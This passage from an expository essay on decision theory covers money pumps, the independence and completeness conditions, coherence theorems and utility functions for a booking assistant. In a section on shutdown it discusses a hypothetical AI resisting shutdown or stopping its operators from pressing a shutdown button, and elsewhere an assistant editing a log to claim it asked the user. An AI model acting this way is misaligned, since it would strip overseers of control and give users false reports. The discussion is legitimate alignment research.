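|---|---|---|
| Pay to lock in B | No choice | D minus the fee |
| Decline | Swap B for A | C |
| Decline | Keep B | D |

She would most like to decline and keep B. But she can predict that if she wins she will take the swap, so declining would give her C. She prefers D minus a small fee to C, so she pays the fee. Whatever the result of the draw, she is worse off by the fee than if she had declined both offers.

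This pump needs someone who prefers A to B outright. In Gustafsson's presentation of the Allais gambles, the alternative to a certain million is a different gamble, with a 10% chance of $5m, an 89% chance of $1m and a 1% chance of nothing. Call it B′. He has a separate pump for people who prefer A to B′ and D to C. With illustrative fees, it works as follows:

1. A coin toss decides whether the person holds B′ or C.
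2. After the toss, a trader offers the gamble they prefer (A in place of B′, or D in place of C) for $2. They will accept in either case.
3. A coin toss between A and D gives a 5% chance of $5m, a 50% chance of $1m and a 45% chance of nothing. A coin toss between B′ and C gives exactly the same chances. Seen from before the toss, the trades change nothing except that the person pays $2.
4. So when the trader offers, before the toss, to cancel the later offers for $1, the person pays. They could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

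This argument relies only on a modest principle about sure losses. Gustafsson notes that Lara Buchak, a philosopher who defends the Allais preferences, accepts a stronger one. The two money pumps rule out only strict reversals, such as preferring A to B but preferring the mixture with B to the mixture with A. The independence condition also forbids preferring A to B while being indifferent between the mixtures, and Gustafsson needs further assumptions to rule that out.

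### Sticking to the plan

The money pumps that work even on someone who foresees them rely on the assumption that when someone reaches a later choice, only what can still happen matters. Gustafsson calls this assumption Decision-Tree Separability. The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that if people choose this way and carry out the plans they make, their preferences must satisfy independence. Someone can therefore keep the Allais preferences and still carry out their plans if they reject separability.

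Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that a risk someone has run is still part of what they have been through, even if it came to nothing, and can properly affect what they choose next. His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin then points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, so she should toss again. She can sensibly answer that he has had his chance.

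In the Allais gambles, then, the winner of the draw still evaluates A and B as parts of the gamble she entered, including the 89% chance of nothing that she escaped. She prefers D to C, so she chooses B, as planned. If someone had offered her A or B with no draw beforehand, she would have chosen A. She never reverses her plan, so she has no reason to pay to commit to it in advance.

The mother's case doesn't settle whether breaking independence is irrational, because she may care about fairness. If so, giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from just giving it to her, and the mother hasn't violated independence. The winner of the Allais draw is harder to defend this way. If she stands next to someone who was offered A or B directly, they have the same options with the same chances, yet Machina's view allows them to choose differently because of a risk she no longer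 faces. It is also unclear how far back such risks should count, since if this morning's draw matters, last year's might too.

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice instead. A resolute person picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if they would otherwise come to prefer something else. The Allais chooser adopts D, wins the draw and takes B because that was the plan.

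She might manage this in several ways, and Gustafsson objects to each. She could take B while still preferring A, but then she acts against her preference at the moment of choice and violates separability. She could change her preferences after winning and prefer B, but he thinks the money-pump argument succeeds if she has to give up her preferences to avoid the pump. Or she could treat taking A after planning to take B as a worse outcome than taking A without such a plan, but he argues that it is irrational to care about that difference.

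In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality doesn't require people to be resolute, because rationality applies to individual actions and not to whole plans. The case for independence is still incomplete, because if resoluteness is permissible, some people with Allais preferences can avoid exploitation without being irrational.

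People find it hard to follow a plan that no longer appeals to them, but a developer can write a program that scores whole policies, picks the best one and never reconsiders. Such a program could have Allais preferences and lose nothing to these money pumps. But its choice between A and B would also depend on what had happened before, so nobody could predict it from those two options alone.

### From people to AI systems

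AI researcher Steve Omohundro brought the argument into his field in 2007 with a paper on self-improving systems. He claimed that any system that doesn't maximise expected utility has vulnerabilities that make it lose resources for no benefit. One of his examples is someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time taking taxis between them.

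Yudkowsky's essay extended the argument from choices that let others exploit you to choices that waste resources. He imagines Robert, a hospital administrator with a budget of $100m, who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If Robert spends $1m on a liver transplant that saves one life, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could have saved more lives with the same money. More generally, unless Robert's choices are consistent with a single price per life, some other way of spending the budget would save more people. (Yudkowsky adds exceptions for options that cost more than what is left of the budget.) No trader is involved, so Robert can't avoid the waste by refusing to trade.

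But Robert's choices fit together because he already has a single aim to compare everything by. The argument is weaker for another of Yudkowsky's examples, an administrator who cares separately about saving children and saving old people. To avoid waste, the administrator has to act as if he traded one group off against the other at some consistent rate, but that doesn't show he has a view about what the rate should be.

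Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes how people went on to use such arguments in AI safety to infer that advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed, meaning that it will consistently do whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had disputed this inference. Grace defends a version in which coherence arguments imply some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. This pressure doesn't guarantee such behaviour, and it could be weak in a system that rarely meets situations where incoherence would leave it worse off.

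### What the complete class theorem proves

Yudkowsky writes that his examples are intuitive arguments, not proofs. He refers readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument that an agent should weigh uncertain outcomes by probabilities.

Suppose the travel assistant has to buy a ticket without knowing whether the user's meeting will move to another day. It has three options, and these are their utilities in each case:

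| Ticket | Meeting stays | Meeting moves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10 | 0 |
| Flexible | 4 | 8 |
| Coach | 6 | 3 |

Neither of the other tickets beats the coach in both columns. But the assistant could toss a coin to choose between the fixed and flexible tickets, which would give an average of 7 if the meeting stays and 4 if it moves. This is better than the coach either way, so buying the coach ticket is a dominated strategy.

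Buying the coach ticket also fails to maximise expected utility, whatever probability $p$ the assistant gives to the meeting staying. The coach ticket has expected utility $6p + 3(1-p)$. It is at least as good as the fixed ticket only if $p$ is at most 3/7, and at least as good as the flexible ticket only if $p$ is at least 5/7, so no probability makes it at least as good as both. The fixed ticket is best when $p$ is above 4/7, and the flexible ticket is best when $p$ is below 4/7.

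The theorem generalises this. With finitely many possible circumstances, observations and actions, and with coin tosses allowed, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances. Plotting each policy as a point, with its utility in each circumstance as a coordinate, shows why. Choosing between policies by coin toss fills in the space between the points. Any undominated policy lies on the outer edge of the resulting shape, where a flat surface can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the tilt of that surface gives the probabilities.

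This result about dominated strategies is valid, but it takes the utilities in the table as given. It also assumes that averaging is the right way to score a coin toss, since otherwise the 7 and the 4 would be meaningless. So the theorem shows that an agent that already has a utility function and averages utilities over known chances should also act as if it had probabilities for unknown circumstances. It can't show that an agent must have a utility function.

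### The dispute over "coherence theorems"

Yudkowsky's essay refers to a large family of coherence theorems that all support expected utility. In 2023 a dispute began over whether this family exists. Sceptics argued that none of the theorems usually listed shows that agents who can't be represented as maximising expected utility must pursue dominated strategies.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and the related ones by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey, connect axioms about preferences to a utility function, but none of them involves dominated strategies. "Dutch book" theorems show that people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but the theorems put no conditions on preferences. Cox's theorem also concerns only degrees of belief. The complete class theorem does involve dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive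 preferences. Omohundro's derivation left out completeness and continuity, and treated the absence of cycles as if it were transitivity.

Money pumps connect preferences to dominated strategies, but they rely on assumptions about how people choose, such as separability, that someone can reasonably reject. Gustafsson's arguments for the full transitivity and independence conditions also assume completeness, though his pumps against strict cycles and strict reversals of independence don't. Much of his case therefore depends on completeness, and an agent with preferential gaps may be able to avoid the pump for completeness by keeping track of what it has turned down. For continuity, he offers only what he calls almost a money-pump argument.

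Critics of the sceptics replied that every theorem has assumptions, and that an informal summary doesn't have to list them all. They offered a small coherence theorem. Suppose that for any two situations, an agent has a price it would pay to move from one to the other, with a negative price meaning that it wants compensation. Suppose also that no series of moves brings it back to where it started with less money. Then if it would pay to move from X to Y and from Y to Z, it must want compensation to move from Z back to X. Otherwise, the three moves would be a money pump, returning it to X with less money.

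This theorem starts from the absence of money pumps, but it rules out only cycles, which is far weaker than establishing expected utility. It also assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every move. The two sides agreed about most of the mathematics but disagreed about whether leaving completeness out of the summary was a serious mistake. The omission is serious for the prediction about AI systems, because completeness is one of the things the prediction is supposed to establish.

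### Reaching a decision at all

Another argument doesn't depend on anyone losing money. Hibbard points out that an agent whose preferences among three options form a cycle may have no favourite. If its rule is to choose an option only when it likes no other available option more, the rule excludes all three, and a program that followed it would have nothing to return.

A developer can let the agent choose from a cycle by using a different rule. Gustafsson discusses one that would permit any of the three options in a simple cycle but still exclude an option such as getting A but paying a pointless fee. The agent could then act, but the developer would have added a rule that isn't part of the user's preferences. The problem is also specific to cycles. Someone with Allais preferences can rank every gamble, so they always have a best choice in a finite list. Someone with a preferential gap between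 two options has no favourite but can pick either without choosing something they like less. Hibbard's point therefore gives developers a practical reason to avoid cycles but doesn't support insisting on independence.

One reason not to insist on the conditions is that some consistent choices take too much computation, a problem the economist Modibo Camara raised in 2022. Suppose the assistant has to choose between train and plane for each of 30 trips, and the user's preferences about one trip depend on what it books for the others. There are more than a billion combinations, and if the dependencies are complicated enough, there may be no quick way to find the best one. Camara showed, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, that choices that satisfy the expected utility axioms and are feasible to compute must look like forms of "choice bracketing", in which a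 person splits a decision into parts and handles them separately.

An assistant that considered each trip by itself would be quick and consistent, but it would ignore the connections the user cares about. Camara also showed that a decision-maker with limited computing power can do better, by its own objective, with shortcuts that look irrational from outside. An assistant that used a rough method to account for the connections might make choices that no utility function fits and still book better trips.

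Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. He suggests that a powerful AI might still look coherent to people, because they couldn't spot the mistakes it couldn't avoid. That may be true of a system much more capable than its users, but it concerns only how the system would look to them. A developer who wants an assistant to serve a user well with a fixed amount of computation may have to give up some consistency.

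## Must a rational person or agent be able to rank every pair of options?

Some people can't rank every pair of options, so no single expected utility function represents their preferences, but they aren't obviously making a mistake. Gustafsson thinks his money-pump argument for completeness is compelling, but people with incomplete preferences can avoid being money-pumped more easily than people with cyclic preferences can.

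### Indifference and gaps

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap by slightly improving one of the options. Suppose someone can have either of two pots, each containing ten one-dollar bills, and she doesn't care which. If we add a dollar to one pot, she wants that one, so she was indifferent before. Now suppose she can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and she prefers neither. If we add a dollar to the egg, she still prefers neither, so she has a preferential gap.

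Unlike the grains of sugar in the coffee example, the dollar is large enough for her to notice, and she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. If she were indifferent between the egg and the album, transitivity would require her to prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, but she doesn't. Giving the egg and the album the same utility therefore misdescribes her preferences.

Having to choose something doesn't guarantee that her preferences are complete. If we offered her the egg or the album many times, she would always take the egg, always take the album, or vary. People sometimes argue that the first two patterns show a preference and the third shows indifference, but someone with a gap might also vary. To tell indifference from a gap, we would need to see whether she keeps varying after we add the dollar.

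Economists have looked for ways to use ordinary choice data to detect incomplete preferences. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility, so that some pairs can't be compared. They show that aggregate choice data can be enough to reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. Rejecting it requires an instrumental variable, roughly something related to people's choices but not to their tastes. They apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

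The economist Amartya Sen explained how someone can choose sensibly without a complete ranking. An option is best if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. When preferences are complete, the best options and the maximal options are the same. For the woman with the gap, neither the egg nor the album is best, but both are maximal, so she can take either without passing up anything she prefers. The egg with a $1 fee wouldn't be maximal, because she could have the egg without the fee.

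### A money pump for completeness

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for completeness in 1997, and Gustafsson develops the idea. Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg with a $1 fee A−. The woman prefers A to A−, but she has a gap between A and B and another between B and A−. She starts with the egg and knows that a trader will make her these offers:

1. She can swap the egg for the album at no charge. If she refuses, the trading ends and she keeps A.
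2. If she swapped, she can now swap the album for the egg and pay $1. If she refuses, she keeps B.

She may accept the first offer because she doesn't prefer A to B, and the second because she doesn't prefer B to A−. If she accepts both, she has her egg back but is a dollar poorer, even though she knew about both offers in advance and could have kept the egg for free.

However, her preferences don't force her to accept either offer. In the pump for cycles, the job candidate paid because every other choice led to something she liked less. The egg owner can refuse either offer and end up with something maximal. If she tossed a fair coin at each offer, she would lose the dollar one time in four. That loss matters, but she can avoid it by choosing more carefully between options she can't rank, without having to rank them.

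Gustafsson tries to show that the owner must take a loss by appealing to a principle of precaution. It says, roughly, that a rational person should avoid a later choice that could leave them worse off and couldn't leave them better off, even if they would be free to choose safely then. This seems too cautious, because an owner who knows she can refuse the second offer, and intends to, has little reason to pay to avoid hearing it.

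### Remembering what you turned down

Thornley suggests a policy for someone with gaps: never choose an option that you like strictly less than one you have already turned down. If the egg owner swaps the egg for the album, she has turned down A. She prefers A to A−, so under this policy she refuses the second offer and keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer A− to the album.

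He argues that the policy never requires anyone to act against a preference, given three assumptions:

- Their strict preferences are transitive.
- They know in advance which trades they will be offered.
- They can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

Suppose someone turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. She knew she would face this choice, so she would have turned down A only if at least one of B and C was no worse than A. The policy could make her act against a preference only by ruling out whichever of B and C she prefers.

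1. Suppose the policy rules out B because she prefers A to B, so she has to take C.
2. Taking C goes against her preferences only if she prefers B to C.
3. If she does, then by transitivity she also prefers A to C.
4. Both B and C are then worse than A, so she wouldn't have turned down A to get there.

Without the transitivity assumption, the policy can forbid a swap she wants to make. Suppose she prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. She turns down A and takes C, knowing that she can then pay a penny to swap C for B. She wants to swap, but the policy forbids it because B with a penny's fee is worse than A, which she turned down.

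Surprises also cause trouble. After she has swapped the egg for the album, the trader might take back the album and let her choose only between the egg with a $1 fee and the egg with a $2 fee. The policy rules out both. But a trader can also use surprises to leave someone with complete preferences worse off, so the problem is her lack of information.

A more basic objection is that the policy makes choices depend on the past. Suppose two people each own a wedding album, and a trader offers each of them an egg in exchange for the album and $1. The first person got her album by trading away the same egg she is now offered, and the second inherited hers. The policy forbids only the first from accepting, although both have the same options and may have the same preferences. The policy therefore violates Gustafsson's assumption that only what can still happen matters. *Money pump arguments assume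 memoryless agents*, an online question about his book, asks why anyone should accept that assumption, since a person can look at the whole sequence of choices and plan accordingly.

Letting the past affect a choice is easier to defend here than in the Allais case, where a resolute chooser had to take a gamble when she would otherwise have preferred the certain million. The album owner has no preference between her two options, so she uses her history only to make a choice that her preferences leave open. But this policy requires a reliable memory. If two software assistants trade for the same user without sharing their records, one can swap the egg for the album and the other can pay to swap the album back for the egg.

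### Several utility functions instead of one

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann studied expected utility theory without completeness. A single utility function can still give a higher expected utility to the preferred lottery in every pair where a person has a preference. But a higher expected utility no longer implies a preference, because the function also gives different values to some pairs of lotteries between which she has no preference.

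A set of functions can do better. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that if preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set $U$ of utility functions such that, for all lotteries $p$ and $q$,

$$p ≽ q \iff \sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \ge \sum_x q(x)\,u(x) \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

If every function in $U$ assigns $p$ at least as high a value as $q$, and at least one assigns it a higher value, the person strictly prefers $p$. If some functions assign a higher value to $p$ and others to $q$, she has a gap in her preferences between them.

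The travel user who could only place TN between 0.70 and 0.85 gives a small example. Suppose they are just as unsure about TA, but always consider it 0.10 worse than TN because of the interruption. Two functions are then enough to describe them. ($G(p)$ is again the plane booking where the assistant asks with probability $p$.)

| Option | $v_1$ | $v_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| PA (plane, asked) | 1 | 1 |
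| $G(0.9)$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| $G(0.8)$ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| TN (train, not asked) | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| TA (train, asked) | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| PN (plane, not asked) | 0 | 0 |

Both functions rank $G(0.9)$ above TN, so the user prefers that plane booking to the train. The functions rank $G(0.8)$ and TN differently, so the user has a gap between those two options. They also rank $G(0.81)$ and TN differently, so slightly improving the plane booking doesn't close the gap.

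The user prefers TN to TA, because both functions put TN higher. If we recorded only a range for each option, we would lose this preference, since TN's range (0.70 to 0.85) overlaps with TA's (0.60 to 0.75).

Adding every weighted average of $v_1$ and $v_2$ to the set would change none of these comparisons, because whenever the two functions rank two options the same way, their averages do too. Nau (2006) proves a related result in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* for people who may also be unsure about the probabilities. Without completeness, their preferences correspond to a convex set of expected utilities, which contains every weighted average of its members.

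When an agent can choose at random, an option can be maximal in Sen's sense and still be worse than a random choice between the other options. Suppose a booking service offers a 60% chance of TN, a 30% chance of PA and a 10% chance of PN. This offer is worth 0.72 under $v_1$ and 0.81 under $v_2$. Neither TN nor $G(0.8)$ beats it on both functions, so it is maximal among the three. But choosing TN with probability 0.6 and $G(0.8)$ with probability 0.4 is worth 0.74 and 0.83, which is better on both, so the assistant should reject the offer.

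### Committees and vetoes

We can also think of the functions as members of a committee. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes someone who would like both pepperoni and mushrooms on a pizza, but can't rank a pepperoni pizza against a mushroom one. One committee member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and both have to agree to any change. So the committee won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or vice versa. Wentworth calls the members subagents, and argues that such a committee can represent any consistent preferences among finitely many options.

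The committee avoids the completeness pump because it never makes the first swap. But it refuses that swap because of an added rule to keep whatever it has, whereas someone with a preferential gap between two options may choose either.

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether this rule is harmless. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine that the two of them share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. These are their utilities:

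| Topping | David Lorell | John Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose half the time they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. With the vetoes, they end up with mushroom and anchovy half the time each, so David averages 2 and John averages 1.5. If they agree in advance to give up both vetoes, they end up with anchovy and pepperoni half the time each, so David averages 2.5 and John averages 2.

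The deal has to change if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose they have anchovy three quarters of the time. If David always gave up his veto, his average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25. So they agree that John will always give up his veto and David will do so with probability 1/3. They then have anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. Both averages rise by 0.25.

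Wentworth and Lorell argue that a deal like this is available whenever someone prefers B (the egg with a dollar) to A (the egg) but can't rank C (the album) against either. They conclude that systems with such gaps have an incentive to commit to a more complete ranking.

The example shows that vetoing trades one at a time can waste opportunities, but not that the agent needs to rank every pair of options. An agent that compares whole plans can see that both functions favour the deal, so it already prefers the deal even though its preferences have gaps. It might still be unable to rank two different deals, one better for David and one better for John. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that their argument isn't fully rigorous. Their committee members ignore the future while trading but consider it when signing the contract, and they have to agree about which offers are likely.

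### Do the gaps survive in what the agent does?

Thornley wants to use gaps in preferences to make AI systems willing to shut down. If a system has complete preferences and is indifferent between a long history and one in which someone shuts it down early, then slightly improving the long history gives it a reason to resist shutdown. A slight improvement needn't give it that reason if it has a gap between the two histories, so Thornley proposes training systems to have gaps between histories of different lengths. This would be of little use if the system ended up acting as though it had no gaps.

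In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) studies a rule much like Thornley's policy. At each choice, the agent considers the plans its preferences permit and picks any that wasn't previously worse than another of them. Petersen proves that an agent that reasons backwards with this rule never accepts a foreseeable sure loss or passes up a foreseeable sure gain, even when uncertain about events. The proof requires only that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity.

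Petersen uses "trammelling" for the worry that repeated choices gradually remove an agent's freedom to choose between options it can't rank, and illustrates a reply to this worry with a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. Wentworth objects that the problem still arises at the start, when the agent picks a plan, because from then on it acts as if it had complete preferences. For example, a system might pick a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button, and then stop its operators from pressing it.

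Petersen replies that picking B once from A, B and a slightly improved A doesn't show a preference for B, because the agent might pick the improved A next time. This answers the claim that the agent secretly has a complete ranking. The gaps in the ranking are meant to keep the system from preferring one shutdown time to another, and other parts of Thornley's proposal are meant to stop it from interfering with the shutdown button. But Wentworth's worry is about what a system does after it has chosen a plan, and Petersen hadn't yet worked out how an agent that met all of Thornley's conditions would behave.

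Unexpected options can leave an agent less free to choose between things it can't rank. Suppose the woman turns down the egg with a dollar and takes the album, and then someone unexpectedly offers her the egg alone in exchange for the album. She can't rank the egg against the album, but under the rule she must keep the album because she has already turned down something better than the egg. Petersen proves a limit on this loss of freedom, provided that the options divide into classes so that two options are comparable only if they are in the same class, and always comparable if they are.

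That condition is stricter than it sounds. The album owner would presumably prefer the egg with a million dollars to the album, so the egg and the album aren't in separate classes in this sense. The travel user can also rank the options once the plane booking is reliable enough. The limit applies better to Thornley's systems, if no improvement to a longer history would make that history comparable with a shorter one.

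Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is to model how advanced AI will behave, rather than to determine whether it really decides by maximising expected utility. He doesn't defend this at length. His claim is plausible for a single sequence of choices, since some utility function often fits whatever the agent did. To predict what the agent will do next time, we would also need to know about the choices it could have made and didn't.

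### Acting for a user with gaps

An assistant can act for a user whose preferences have gaps by using the set of utility functions. If every function ranks the same ticket highest, the assistant buys that ticket. If not, it may buy any ticket that is not beaten by another ticket or by a random choice among the others. For the travel user, it may choose either TN or $G(0.8)$ but should reject TA, which is worse than both.

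The assistant should sometimes ask the user instead of settling a gap in their preferences itself. In *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, Hill (2016) proposes that someone's preferences are indeterminate exactly when their confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. Hill's theory is about uncertain beliefs, but a similar rule makes sense for uncertain tastes. The assistant could choose between two cheap tickets that the user can cancel, but ask the user when the tickets are expensive or can't be cancelled.

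This user dislikes interruptions during train bookings, so the assistant would do better to ask in advance how often it may fail to ask about a plane ticket before they would rather take the train. If they answer "one time in four", TN is worth 0.75 and $G(0.8)$ is better. If they still can't say, their preferences may really have a gap here, and asking again would only annoy them.

The assistant also needs to remember which options it has turned down. Suppose it exchanges the user's train ticket for a plane ticket that the user can't rank against it, and later pays £10 to change back. The user now has the original ticket and £10 less, even though no trader planned this. If the assistant had a record of the first exchange, it would refuse the second. If the user's meeting has moved in the meantime, the assistant should compare the tickets again, because the earlier choice was about a different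 trip.

Gaps in the user's ranking also give the developer some discretion. Whenever the user can't rank two tickets, the assistant could buy the one that pays the developer a commission without going against the user's preferences about tickets. A user who minds this has a preference about how the assistant chooses, and the developer would have to include that preference separately.

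## Can preferences about the agent's own actions go into the utility function?

A utility function can represent the user's preferences about the agent's actions, as long as the outcomes it ranks include those actions. Economists often rank only end results, such as who owns what, which can make ordinary good manners look irrational.

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, describes a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host sat him in the most comfortable chair, but who won't take it himself and so picks a less comfortable one. If his options are just chairs, he has chosen one he likes less. Sen resolves this by distinguishing the culmination outcome, which is the end result (here, who sits where), from the comprehensive outcome, which also includes the process that led to it. The guest is choosing among comprehensive outcomes, and his ranking of them is consistent: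 he likes being given the most comfortable chair more than choosing a less comfortable one, which he likes more than taking the most comfortable one himself.

The guest's preferences show chooser dependence, since his ranking of the same chairs depends on who chooses. Preferences can also show menu dependence, where the ranking of two options depends on what else is available. Suppose someone prefers mangoes to apples but won't take the last mango from a fruit basket. She takes a mango when offered two mangoes and an apple, but takes the apple when there is only one mango. A history always shows who acted, but it shows the menu only if the states describe the available options.

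Sen argues that being responsible for a choice can change how a person ranks the results. This matters for an assistant because either the user or the assistant could make the choice in any booking. The travel user might readily buy the expensive plane ticket but object if the assistant bought it unasked. If the assistant asks first, the user makes the choice.

Chooser dependence also makes it risky for an assistant to copy the choices users make for themselves. The woman at the fruit basket would be pleased if someone else gave her the last mango. An assistant that watched her take the apple and concluded that she prefers apples would give her the wrong fruit.

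### When the final state is enough

Developers often find it easier to score only the state in which a task ends. A utility function over final states gives the same number to all histories that end in the same state, so it can represent the user's preferences only if the user is indifferent between those histories. If the user is indifferent, and a utility function over histories represents the user's preferences, the developer can give each final state the number that function assigns to every history ending there.

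The travel user fails this test twice. PA and PN share a final state, and so do TN and TA, but the user isn't indifferent within either pair. The earlier user who wanted questions only to catch wrong dates would pass.

The developer could try to rescue the final state by adding a log entry that says whether the assistant asked. PA and PN would then end in different states, and a function over final states could tell them apart. But the user cares about the question and not about the log. An assistant that could edit the log would get the same number for writing "asked" as for asking, so this works only if the assistant can't alter the record. (Developers use the same device when they give rewards step by step.)

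### Scoring the ticket and the conduct separately

Once conduct is part of the outcome, it is tempting to score it on its own. The developer would give each ticket some points, give asking some points, and add the two. This works only if

$$u(\text{PA}) + u(\text{TN}) = u(\text{PN}) + u(\text{TA}).$$

Each side contains one plane ticket, one train ticket, one question and one purchase without a question, so scoring the ticket and the question separately would give both sides the same total. For this user, the left side is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and the right side is 0 + 0.6 = 0.6. Changing the scale doesn't make the totals equal. If PA is 100 and PN is −50, for example, they are 170 and −10.

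We can also put the test as a choice between two lotteries, each with an even chance of the assistant buying either ticket. In the first, it asks only when it buys the plane ticket (½PA + ½TN). In the second, it asks only when it buys the train ticket (½PN + ½TA). Both therefore give a 50% chance of a question. Someone whose utility was a sum of separate scores for the ticket and the question would be indifferent between these lotteries. The travel user strongly prefers the first, which has an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.3 for the second.

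Asking adds 1 to the utility of a plane booking but subtracts 0.2 from the utility of a train booking, so no single bonus for asking can represent both effects, even if the developer only wants to rank the four histories correctly. The developer needs a term for each combination, for example 0.8 for a train ticket, 1 for asking about a plane ticket and −0.2 for asking about a train ticket.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, calls the assumption that the goodness of a whole equals the sum of the goodness of its parts "atomism", and notes that G. E. Moore warned against it in 1903. Developers still have a practical reason to want it, because scoring ten yes-or-no features separately takes about ten numbers, while scoring every combination takes 1,024. The assumption does hold for some users. If PA were worth 1, TA 0.7, PN 0.3 and TN 0, asking would add 0.7 to either ticket, and a fixed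 bonus for asking would represent the user's preferences exactly.

### Where decision theories put acts

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities as given and allows any outcomes, including histories that contain the assistant's actions. But the user has to be able to compare every lottery over those histories, and some descriptions of outcomes make this impossible. Suppose a user cares whether the assistant gambled with their booking, and the developer describes one outcome as "a train ticket, bought without taking any risk". That outcome can't be a prize in a lottery, because an assistant that got the ticket through a lottery would have taken a risk.

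This problem is worse in Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which derives probabilities as well as utilities from a person's preferences. In this theory, states are the ways the world might be, consequences are what the person ends up with, and an act is a rule that assigns a consequence to every state. Two acts with the same consequences in every state count as the same act. So if the consequences are only tickets and the user always says yes, asking first and paying without asking are the same act, and the user can't prefer one to the other.

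The obvious fix, making "plane ticket, after asking" a consequence, is hard to reconcile with Savage's theory, which requires every consequence to be available from some act in every state. If the user's phone is off in one state, some act would still have to result in a plane ticket after asking in that state, and the user would have to rank that act against others. Robert Aumann raised a related objection in a 1971 letter to Savage, using the example of a man who would value things differently if his wife died in an operation. Savage granted the difficulty but thought people could still consider such acts hypothetically. A user could perhaps imagine getting an answer from a phone that is off, but it isn't clear how much a developer could learn from their preferences about it.

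Richard Jeffrey's theory, which relies on mathematics by Ethan Bolker, has no such separation. It ranks propositions, and "the assistant asks" is as good a proposition as "the user gets a plane ticket". The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. For two propositions X and Y that can't both be true,

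$$D(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)D(X) + P(Y)D(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}.$$

Suppose the user assigns a probability of 0.4 to each of PA and TN, and 0.1 to each of PN and TA. "The assistant asks" is true in PA and TA, so its desirability is (0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6)/0.5 = 0.92. "The assistant doesn't ask" has a desirability of (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0)/0.5 = 0.64.

No impossible acts are needed, but these numbers can mislead. Asking gets a much higher utility partly because questions usually accompany plane bookings, so a question is evidence that the ticket is for a plane, which the user prefers. An assistant that already knows it is buying a train ticket should compare "train, asked" with "train, not asked", and not asking is better. Philosophers have argued for decades about what to do when an act is a sign of something good but doesn't cause it. Jeffrey's theory also determines less than von Neumann and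 Morgenstern's, since preferences among propositions usually don't fix a single set of probabilities, and the utilities can vary by more than a change of zero and unit.

If a developer can estimate how often the assistant's messages get through, they don't need to derive probabilities from the user's preferences. Ranking lotteries over histories is then simpler than using either theory, as long as the descriptions of the histories don't rule out chance.

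### Bans that no benefit can outweigh

Suppose the user also tells the assistant never to lie to anyone, whatever the benefit. If the user won't accept even the smallest risk of a lie, their preferences violate continuity, like those of the earlier user who wanted above all to avoid unapproved air fares.

*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes one way to write such a ban into a utility function, in which each agent assigns infinite disvalue to its own lies. But any action with a positive chance of a lie then has an expected utility of minus infinity, so a one-in-a-million risk of lying counts as just as bad as a near certainty. Using one function for lies and a second to break ties, as for the earlier user, avoids this problem, but the second function would again hardly ever matter.

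As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out, moral principles developed for cases of certainty are often hard to extend to risk. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, discuss a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and nobody knows whether he means to kill them. If killing an innocent person is always wrong but killing an attacker may be permissible, someone has to decide what probability of innocence is too high to permit shooting him.

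Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers and finds a problem with each:

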